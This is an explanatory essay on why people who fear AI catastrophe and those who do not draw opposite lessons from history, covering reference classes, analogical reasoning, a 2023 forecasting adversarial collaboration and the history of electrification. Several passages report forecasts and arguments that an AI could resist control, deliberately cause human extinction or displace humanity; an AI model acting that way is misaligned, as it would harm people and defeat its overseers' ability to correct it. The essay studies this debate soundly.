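# Why people who fear AI catastrophe and people who do not read history differently

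## How past cases are used as evidence about AI

Researchers and forecasters have long disagreed about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some see a real chance of it, while others who know the technology just as well think it very unlikely. In one study where members of both groups discussed the risk with each other, the median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent in the first group and 0.12 percent in the second.

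The two groups accept most of the same facts about AI systems, but they compare AI with different past cases, and both say that history supports them. Who is right depends partly on the individual cases, such as electricity, the industrial revolution, the spread of humans and nuclear power, and partly on when a past case is evidence about a new one. Philosophers and psychologists worked on that second question long before anyone applied it to AI.

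### The concerned and the optimists

The concerned are people who think there is a substantial chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe this century. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold the most extreme form of this view. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is also prominent in this group. The concerned tend to cite as precedents the arrival of humans among less intelligent species and the few occasions when economic growth suddenly sped up.

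Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, does not fully belong to either side. He reads the history of economic growth as a sign that another enormous acceleration may come, but he expects it to happen across the whole economy rather than begin with one AI system that outpaces everyone else. So a person can accept the growth data that people who fear catastrophe like to cite and still reject their prediction of disaster.

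The optimists, whom forecasting studies call skeptics, think a global catastrophe from AI is very unlikely. They reach this view through three arguments, and each relies on a different kind of historical evidence.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among those who expect the effects of AI to be slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, and Prospect magazine contrasted it with the forecasts of "AI prophets" such as Kokotajlo. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not imply a small effect. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because firms must first build applications and then reorganize their work around them. They also argue that benefits and risks both arise mainly when people deploy AI, so they think faster progress in the laboratory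 matters less than it seems to. They still expect AI to bring the usual harms of new technology under capitalism, including inequality.

Others, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, expect AI to bring fast, beneficial change. For evidence, they look to the history of safety. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) points out that engineers made cars, planes and electricity much safer by releasing one version after another and fixing what went wrong, and says that the same process has made chatbots far more controllable. If AI turned out to spread through the economy much faster than electricity did, that would undermine a large part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but would not weaken the Mechanize founders' argument.

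The remaining optimists are forecasters who start from frequencies and need no particular theory of AI. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib, describes the same habit in another field. Caplan trusts the long-run trend over the latest news when the two conflict. In 2009, just after a large Democratic victory, Caplan bet that Republicans would win back at least part of the federal government within eight years, and won the bet in 2010. A forecaster who brings this habit to AI asks how often a new technology or a predicted disaster has ended in global catastrophe. Because none has so far, the forecaster starts with a very low estimate.

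### Base rates and the outside view

The vocabulary for this kind of reasoning comes largely from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman explains it through a textbook project from the 1970s, for which he had assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of good progress, each member privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take. The estimates clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

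Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team as slightly below average. Yet he had earlier made the same optimistic guess as everyone else. The book took eight more years to finish, and nobody ever used it.

The other teams are a reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups a new case in order to predict it. The 40 percent is a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred within that class. When the team estimated from its outline and the chapters it had written, it took the inside view, predicting from the details and causes of its own case. Fox's answer gave the outside view, a prediction from the record of similar cases. Kahneman recommends combining the two by starting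 from the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case. To estimate the height of a woman in New York, for example, one might start from the average for women there and raise the estimate on learning that her son plays center for the school basketball team.

One anecdote is weak evidence, and Kahneman calls the close match in this one a fluke. Experiments provide better evidence. The LessWrong page *Inside/Outside View* summarizes one in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline on average but finished one day before. When the experimenters asked about earlier essays, the students said they had usually finished one day before the deadline, but they had not used this knowledge in their predictions. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes the underlying error as a strong tendency to treat each problem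 as unique.

Optimists can fairly ask whether the concerned are making that error about AI. But Kahneman says the advice applies only if the reference class is properly chosen. Fox had little trouble choosing one because he knew of several teams that had attempted the same job.

### The reference class problem

The reference class problem is that most events belong to many classes at once, and the base rates differ from class to class. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) illustrates it with a criminal case. In December 1991, officers at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York caught Charles Shonubi carrying 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total for all eight. The first estimate multiplied 427.7 by eight, giving about 3.4 kilograms, but a higher court rejected it for lack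 of "specific evidence". The next estimate used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport over the same period. But Shonubi also belonged to other classes, including all smugglers at the airport, Nigerian smugglers at any airport, and toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, where he worked days. Each class would have given a different estimate.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1949 using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A narrower class fits the case better but contains fewer examples, so its statistics tend to be less reliable. The first estimate in effect used the narrowest class of all, which contains only Charles Shonubi.

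Narrowing the class of past cases makes it much harder to rule out a high rate of catastrophe. Suppose a class holds 300 past technologies, none of which caused a global catastrophe. If the true rate were 1 percent, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no catastrophes (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is roughly 0.05). If a forecaster decides that only ten of the 300 are enough like AI to count, the chance of seeing no catastrophes would be about the same even with a true rate of 26 percent. To rule out rates above 0.12 percent by the same standard, a forecaster would need about 2,500 cases without a catastrophe, all alike in the ways that matter. Counting alone therefore cannot rule out rates above 0.12 percent unless the class is very broad, and critics can then object that most of its members have little to do with AI.

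Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, doubts that even a careful rule would pick out the right class. One reason is that classes cannot all be ranked by narrowness. Men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither is narrower than the other. Hájek also argues that the problem arises on all the common interpretations of probability, so a forecaster cannot escape it by defining probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency.

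Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, added a requirement that helps more. A class should be divided only by features that are relevant to the outcome. Within a class *A*, a feature *C* is relevant to an outcome *B* when

P(*B* | *A*, *C*) ≠ P(*B* | *A*),

that is, when learning that a member of *A* also has *C* changes the probability of *B*. For a 40-year-old American man wondering whether he will be alive in fifteen years, heavy smoking passes this test and eye color presumably does not. Insurers can check such things because they have the deaths of a great many smokers and non-smokers on file. With AI, the features in dispute are ones like "can outthink the people who made it", and there is no file of earlier technologies with and without that feature from which to compute the left-hand side. A person who calls the feature relevant, or irrelevant, is relying on some account of what causes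 catastrophes.

David Manheim, a superforecaster (a generalist with a record of accurate short-term predictions in forecasting tournaments), draws a similar lesson from ordinary forecasting questions. One example in Manheim (2020), *Multitudinous outside views*, is whether the North Korean ruler Kim Jong Un will stay alive. Male life expectancy in the country is 68. Kim's father died at 70, his grandfather at 82 and his brother at 46. A better reference class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's ruler was killed after giving up a nuclear program, but Kim is its only member. Manheim argues that which class looks natural depends on the forecaster's model of the world, and he advises consulting several classes without trusting any one of them. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much weight each class should get.

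### Reference class tennis

When two people each have a favorite class, the argument can go back and forth without end. Yudkowsky named this "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, takes a single event, the arrival of AI that does the research needed to make better AI (recursive self-improvement), and puts it into three classes:

- A blogger on the same site had grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or bad. By the blogger's count such beliefs have come true zero percent of the time, so nothing much will happen.
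- Hanson grouped it with the great jumps in growth, namely animal brains, humans, farming and industry. On that basis the next jump would bring a much faster economy.
- Yudkowsky, if forced to play, would group it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious.

Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that the event obviously belonged to one class. Yudkowsky does not dispute the experiments on students and deadlines, where the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. He thinks the origin of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI are not nearly that alike, and he suspects that people reach their conclusion first and then look for a class to support it.

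Hanson answered in the comments that the two views lie on a continuum. Both rest on abstractions, and their value depends on how well grounded those abstractions are. Yudkowsky's reasoning relied on "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson wanted to see the track record of people who had used those terms to make predictions. This is a fair demand. Yudkowsky's complaint shows that a base rate means little until someone has defended the choice of reference class, but it doesn't show that a causal story about an unprecedented machine is more reliable. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued in 2005 over whether AI has any precedent close enough for an outside view.

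Narayanan and Kapoor group AI with electricity and the internet because they expect its effects to arrive gradually. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* replies that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones.

Arguments over which past cases are comparable can sometimes be resolved. Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, observes that they stop once people have a good explanation of the phenomenon. Goodhart's law, for example, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a ministry rewards schools for test scores, the schools find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. People who understand this mechanism can also see where the law will fail, without arguing about whether central banking is like schooling. A shoe factory's manager won't bother to falsify sales figures to sway the central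 bank, because the factory's sales are too small a part of national output.

### When an analogy supports a prediction

Many of the precedents in the AI debate are single cases, so there is no frequency to compute. People who argue from them are arguing by analogy, and philosophers have a fairly well-developed account of when such arguments work. The arguer points to known features that a past case and a new case share, then infers that some further feature or outcome of the past case will probably appear in the new one too.

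Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences does not work as a test of an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a counterexample. "Has the same color as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same color tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so, however many formal similarities the two relations shared.

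To use a past case as evidence, we need a connection between the shared features and the outcome. The philosopher Mary Hesse made this connection central to her 1966 account of analogy. She distinguished the similarities between two cases from the relations within each case, and required the relations within the past case to be causal, meaning that the shared features must have helped bring about the outcome. She also required that the new case not be known to lack the properties and causes that were essential to the old one. For example, physicists once modeled heat on the flow of a fluid. When they learned that heat is not conserved, the analogy no longer met Hesse's standard, because conservation was central to how fluids flow.

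Paul Bartha's 2010 version is somewhat looser and easier to apply. The person offering the analogy must first explain how the shared features were connected with the outcome in the past case. There must then be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, which means there is no critical disanalogy. A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that someone offers as a reason not to carry a conclusion from one to the other. It is critical only if it affects a feature the connection depended on.

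Put plainly, the test for any historical precedent is this:

1. What, in the past case, brought about the outcome?
2. Does AI share that cause?
3. If someone points to a difference, does the difference remove or weaken that cause?

A similarity or difference between a past case and a new one matters to a prediction only if it affects the outcome. Some differences make the prediction stronger. For example, biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which lends some support to the idea of life on Mars. The case for life is stronger for Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer and so less like Antarctica, because cold makes life less likely.

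The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a strict causal requirement for analogies excludes too much. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve particulars in which lightning and laboratory electricity agreed. Because laboratory electricity was also drawn to points, he predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. The prediction was a good one, even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve particulars and the attraction to points. But Franklin could propose an experiment to test his prediction, whereas nobody can run the experiment of building an AI able to overpower humanity and seeing what it does. An analogy about AI therefore has to depend more on its causal explanation than Franklin's did.

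An analogy often shows only that an idea deserves to be taken seriously, and turning that into a probability is a separate and difficult step. The dispute over AI draws on both analogies and base rates, which produce different kinds of results. A base rate is a number from the start, whereas the fate of species that met early humans might persuade someone that AI is dangerous without giving any reason to put the risk at 20 percent rather than 2 percent.

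In the better exchanges between the two sides, people already object to a comparison by naming a difference that could change the result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the training of AI with natural selection, which gave humans tastes that would have been hard to predict, such as a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that selection could act only on the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. If that is correct, AI training is less subject to the indirectness that made human tastes so hard to predict, so the objection is relevant. Pointing out only that evolution took millions of years and training takes months would not be enough, unless the slowness affected the result.

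The cause behind the Mechanize founders' own precedent must also hold for AI. Cars and planes became safer because people survived the failures and could correct the next model. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers will get only one try with an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. If so, they could not correct the next model after a failure. The founders accept that this difference would matter if it were real, but they deny that it is. They expect a long period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, which would give people time to notice problems and fix them.

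## What forecasters on the two sides said when asked to explain their estimates

The estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent come from a project run in April and May 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Its staff wanted to know why thoughtful people disagree so widely about the danger from AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call their method adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would bring them closer together.

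### How the 2023 collaboration worked

Eleven of the participants were optimists from a tournament the institute held in 2022, where each had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent and explained the estimate well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven, who were concerned, were AI safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the field, and several also had good public records on short-range forecasts. The organizers found them by asking for names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and from the wider effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

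The project lasted eight weeks. The median optimist spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Part of the difference came from extra preparation. The organizers asked the optimists to read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most optimists also attended question sessions with experts on AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarized each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Most of the remaining discussion took place on a private forum.

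The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Only two outcomes counted: human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Optimists | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

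Because the definition is so strict, someone could expect AI to kill billions of people and still give a low estimate. The organizers therefore also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant said 32 percent and the median optimist said 1 percent. The ratio between the two estimates is much smaller than on the main question, but the groups clearly disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

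The forecasters' estimates changed little over two months of discussion. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the public and political response to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, rather than to anything an optimist had said. One of the six had come to better understand how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the optimists, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, is the peer-reviewed account of the discussions.

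### Explanations that the results count against

After the 2022 tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander and others suggested that the forecasters hadn't had time to absorb the case for worrying about AI. That is harder to believe of the participants in the 2023 project, who spent 80 hours on the question. In a survey at the end of the project, they listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned gave much the same arguments for optimism as the optimists did: it is very hard to kill everyone, the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical, and people will probably notice problems and deal with them. The optimists also gave a recognizable account of the other side's arguments, including the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), and the pressure on companies to be less careful.

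The match wasn't perfect. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out that the optimists' version of the concerned group's case omits the argument that group put first, that human survival requires many things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues also accept that a person can summarize an argument without understanding it deeply. They call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems more accurate.

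Different expectations about the next few years explain little of the gap either. If they were the cause, the two groups should agree once they know how those years turn out. The organizers collected more than thirty possible events, nearly all with a deadline of 2030, and asked participants how likely each was and how high they would put the risk by 2100 if it happened. For a typical pair of opponents, learning whether the most informative event had happened would close only about 5 percent of the gap. Nobody gave estimates for several of these events happening together, though, so a run of surprises might have a larger effect.

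The optimists and the concerned participants both expect very capable AI, but they disagree about what happens after it is developed. The median optimist gave a 90 percent chance that AI able to outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains will be developed by 2100. The median concerned participant gave 88 percent.

### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period, the next thousand years. These included the loss of half the world's population, a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale, and extinction, whether caused by AI (by accident or on purpose) or by people using AI. The median concerned participant saw a 40 percent chance of at least one of these outcomes and the median optimist a 30 percent chance, though the two groups expected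 them at very different times.

| At least one bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to 100. Even for the period before 2100, the concerned group's estimate is less than five times the optimists' estimate. The very large ratio on the main question comes from the estimates for extinction, especially extinction that AI causes without any person intending it. The concerned group gave a 12 percent chance that an AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, and the optimists gave 0.02 percent. For people using AI to cause extinction, the figures were 0.5 and 0.03 percent. For a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI, the optimists' median was higher, at 4 percent compared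 with 2 percent for the concerned group.

The groups may be closest on harms that people do to each other with a new tool because history has many examples of them, and furthest apart on a machine that pursues its own goals because history has none. The survey did not test this explanation, but it fits what participants said about evidence.

The organizers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the optimists, three of whom said never. The question used a historical comparison, counting AI as the main force only if it was at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

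Optimists expected AI to beat people at almost all mental work by 2100 but not to take over for another 350 years. In their written reasons and in follow-up calls with three of them, they explained the delay partly by pointing to the history of technology. They had seen from self-driving cars how long the last few difficult tasks can take. They expected physical skills to arrive later than mental ones, and they thought people might decide against using powerful AI widely or find it too expensive. A participant with the pseudonym Blake observed that people had often wrongly predicted the death of an old technology because they underestimated how attached its users were to it. Some optimists thought AI would remain a tool, with effects more like those of the internet. Rosenberg and colleagues still list the long delay among the questions that need more research.

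Many of these optimists saw the slow pace of past change as a reason to expect danger later, and only partly as a reason to expect none. James, another optimist, said that an estimate for the 22nd century or beyond would be "substantially different". Several found even their own low estimates alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If AI took control of events within decades, as the concerned expect, these optimists would lose one of the main reasons they gave for their low estimates.

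### Two starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded from the discussions that the groups' differences went beyond AI. The optimists tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and so thought the sudden end of humanity unlikely. The concerned started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrived. For example, large mammals died out on most continents after humans spread across the world. On this view, humanity is in serious trouble as soon as AI becomes much more capable than people.

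Both groups accepted the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The optimists thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves. How surprising a claim seems depends on the past cases it is compared with, and each side judged the other's claim against its own reference class, so the saying cannot settle which reference class to use.

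Participants sometimes drew opposite lessons from the same precedent. Teshi, who was concerned, expected an AI far more capable than humans to decide the future of the planet, much as humans now shape its surface more than other mammals do. Blake replied to this kind of argument that people kill cockroaches at home, but no society has set out to exterminate them, and most cockroach species don't live near people anyway. Xander, on the concerned side, answered that an AI could destroy people without hating them, to get the resources they use. They disagreed about how a more powerful species or machine would come to wipe out a weaker one, and whether the analogy holds depends on that kind of causal question.

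The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. The concerned were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, and some said that reference classes helped little with a technology so unlike earlier ones. The optimists doubted that theoretical arguments of this kind predict much. Gus, an optimist, was wary of thought experiments after spending time on them at college. Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", and cited the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. Stella, who was concerned, put the optimists' objection more exactly by saying that long arguments built on vague concepts such as "intelligence" are also a reference class, and are often wrong. The optimists were in effect applying a base rate to the case for danger itself, much as Hanson had when he asked about the track record of people who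 reason from "self-improving" machines.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed whether this is a difference in worldview. One asked whether the concerned also trust multi-step arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they are attached to. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions the two sides defend. Someone who expects the future to be like the past can point to the record, but someone who expects a break has to explain why, and the explanation will have several steps. A third agreed but thought this did not help the concerned, because long arguments about the future usually fail. This reader thought it was a very bad sign that the case for danger had not persuaded people chosen for their good predictions.

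The 2023 project's questions were only about AI, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. The second reader's suggestion is plausible but incomplete. The concerned group also had a historical precedent, the arrival of humans, so the groups did not simply divide into people who use history and people who use theory. The third reader's argument depends on how far skill at forecasting the next year or two carries over to questions about 2100, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

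### Whose change of mind would matter

Participants said they would pay much more attention if people like themselves changed their minds than if the other side's experts did. One question asked them to suppose that by 2030 at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Nate Soares, had halved their estimates of the risk. The median estimate among concerned participants would then fall to 6 percent, while the median among optimists would stay at 0.10 percent. Seven of the nine optimists who answered said they would not change their estimates.

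In answer to another question, participants said how their estimates would change if the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament came to see at least a 5 percent chance of extinction from AI. The median optimist's estimate would rise to 1 percent, about ten times the original figure, and the median concerned participant's would rise from 25 percent to 28 percent.

Both groups expected to learn little from these questions, but the optimists expected to learn less. The organizers scored each question by how much a participant expected to learn from its answer, on a scale where 100 percent means as much as learning whether the catastrophe happens. The question about superforecasters scored 0.43 percent for the median concerned participant, while the question about alignment researchers scored zero for the median optimist.

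Rosenberg and colleagues think participants who saw people they trust change their minds would probably take it as a sign that new and convincing evidence had appeared, rather than simply copy them. They would not draw that conclusion from a change among people whose reasoning they already consider poor. Gus made this point about the alignment researchers, saying that if they had not been convincing by now, their moving to a lower estimate was no clear reason to follow them. This makes the dispute hard to settle by appeal to authority, since forecasters must first decide which authorities reason well enough for their opinions to count as evidence.

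### How far the results reach

The sample was small, and the organizers picked people because they disagreed. The gap between 20 percent and 0.12 percent therefore shows how far apart two selected groups were, but it is weak evidence of how opinion varies among experts in general. The funder's staff and the effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants, and people from one social circle may share habits of reasoning that other worried researchers do not have. All of the concerned were domain experts and most of the optimists were superforecasters, so the study also cannot separate the effect of a person's views on AI from the effect of their training.

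Participants may also have been poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates. Yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

The findings about worldviews rest on less evidence than the forecasts do. The organizers drew them from what people said in calls, surveys and forum posts, and did not measure attitudes to evidence separately. They write "We do not know why" about the fact that some people trust theoretical arguments while others look to past cases, but they mention knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. The optimists met deadlines more reliably and spent longer on each question, so they may be more conscientious, but this is a guess from the behavior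 of 22 people.

### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides a partial check using a very different method. It analyzed what guests said about AI on the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series that features many scientists and technologists, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model compared both versions with the original remarks and produced a final one. The models sorted the premises into five types: definitions, facts about the present, forecasts, claims about what causes what, and value judgments. About three quarters of the conclusions needed premises that the guest had left unstated, which the models filled in. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments, and neither had reservations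 about 196 of them.

The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. In 82 percent of the pairs, the conclusions conflicted, meaning that one person could not consistently hold both. The share was only 37 percent for conclusions about AI's effect on jobs and 26 percent for those about its effect on human relationships. So optimists and pessimists about existential risk mostly disagree about the same questions.

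The models looked for the root disagreements between two arguments, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled every other point. The two columns below would match if people disagreed about each type of premise as often as they used it.

| Type of premise (existential risk) | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
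| Facts about the present | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts. Facts come up constantly, but speakers dispute them much less than their share of the premises would suggest. The pessimists' most common causal story was that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Optimists most often replied that there is no credible path to such a system in the near term, and some added that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals because people design it. Koçak and colleagues summarize this as a dispute between design and emergence, or whether AI is an artifact whose makers can foresee its behavior or a process that develops in ways they can't foresee.

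In both the podcast study and the 2023 collaboration, people on the two sides wanted much the same outcomes but disagreed about what would happen. The podcast study also slightly supports the idea that people who predict a break with the past have more to explain. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47.

But the podcast study can't confirm that the two sides trust different kinds of evidence. None of its five types of disagreement covers disputes over precedents or over beliefs such as "long theoretical arguments are usually wrong", so these would have to be counted under another type or left out. For example, the study classifies one disagreement between the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as factual, although it is about whether past success with countermeasures carries over to disasters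 that allow no recovery. The shares in the table therefore do not show how much of the disagreement is about history. One host also chose all the guests, and the study compares public statements they made without a chance to answer each other.

The role of history is easier to see in the debate about jobs. The December 2025 abstract of *Why They Disagree* traced that debate to whether past theories still apply, and labeled the two positions "evolution" and "revolution". The September 2026 revision dropped this wording from the abstract but kept the idea, calling it "continuity versus rupture". Seventeen speakers argued that automating routine tasks moves people into higher-level work, and others argued that new jobs have made up for lost ones in the past. Some pessimists answered that this will not happen again because AI can now automate thinking itself. In the revised study, 47.8 percent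 of the root disagreements about jobs are over forecasts and only 7.5 percent are over facts, which suggests that the speakers mostly accept the same account of earlier automation but differ over whether AI will follow that pattern.

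## Electricity, computers and the slow spread of new technology

Electricity is the best-known precedent for the view that AI will change the world slowly. Economists call it a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that leads to further inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for gradual change on diffusion, the spread of a technology into real use, including the changes in work and institutions that this requires. Electricity took about forty years to transform American factories, and economic historians have explained why in some detail.

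### Why factories took decades to gain from electric motors

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and manufacturers probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factories of the time. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows along the shafts. The whole system turned from morning to night, however few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop an entire factory.

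At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Later, many owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. The large gains came only with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, usually on one floor. The buildings could be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy shafting, and engineers could alter one department without shutting down the rest.

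Electric motors provided about 5 percent of the power driving machinery in American factories in 1899 and about 25 percent in 1909, according to horsepower figures in Historical Statistics of the United States. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Productivity also rose late. For about three decades, manufacturing output grew by less than 1 percent a year relative to the labor and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year on the same measure, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

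Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electric motors. Their old plants still worked, and tearing them down to build around the motors would have lost money. Power from the utilities became much cheaper only after 1914–1917. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories through practice, in many industries and places. The boom that followed also had causes other than electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before, and employers reorganized their workforces to get more from each worker.

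Britain started later and caught up quickly. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright's explanation is that a follower can adopt a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Some of the American delay was therefore time spent learning how to use electric motors, and such learning may take much longer for some technologies than for others.

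### The computer paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Businesses had been buying computers for years, yet productivity growth in the United States had fallen to historic lows.

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, offered an explanation in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A dynamo is an electric generator. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's central comparison. In 1900, Edison's lamp and first power station were about as old as the first memory chips and microprocessors were when David wrote. Only 3 percent of American homes had electric light in 1900. Judging electricity by that year's economic statistics would have meant badly underestimating it, and David thought it was likewise too early to be disappointed in computers.

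The figures supported this. Computing equipment provided at most 1.5 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and about 14 percent in 1990. David and Wright estimate that by the late 1980s computers had spread about as far through the economy as electrification had through manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century. Productivity growth then picked up in the 1990s, and David seemed to have been right.

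David and Wright wrote that the history of electricity could show that it was too early to give up on computers, but not that a surge in productivity had to come or how fast computers would spread, because that depended on decisions people had yet to make. The same caution applies to anyone who uses electricity to predict that AI will take decades to spread.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor cite David's work in their April 2025 essay. They also divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into stages and argue that something slows each one down. They count four stages in a guide published that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

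| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers make AI more capable | Hardware, cost, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | Firms build something useful from the methods | Making it reliable; knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Learning what they are good for and changing habits |
| Adaptation | Organizations, laws and norms change to suit them | Regulation, and the need for many parties to act together |

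Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk use software as an example. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a method. A code editor built on one is a product, and individuals who make simple apps with it are early adopters.

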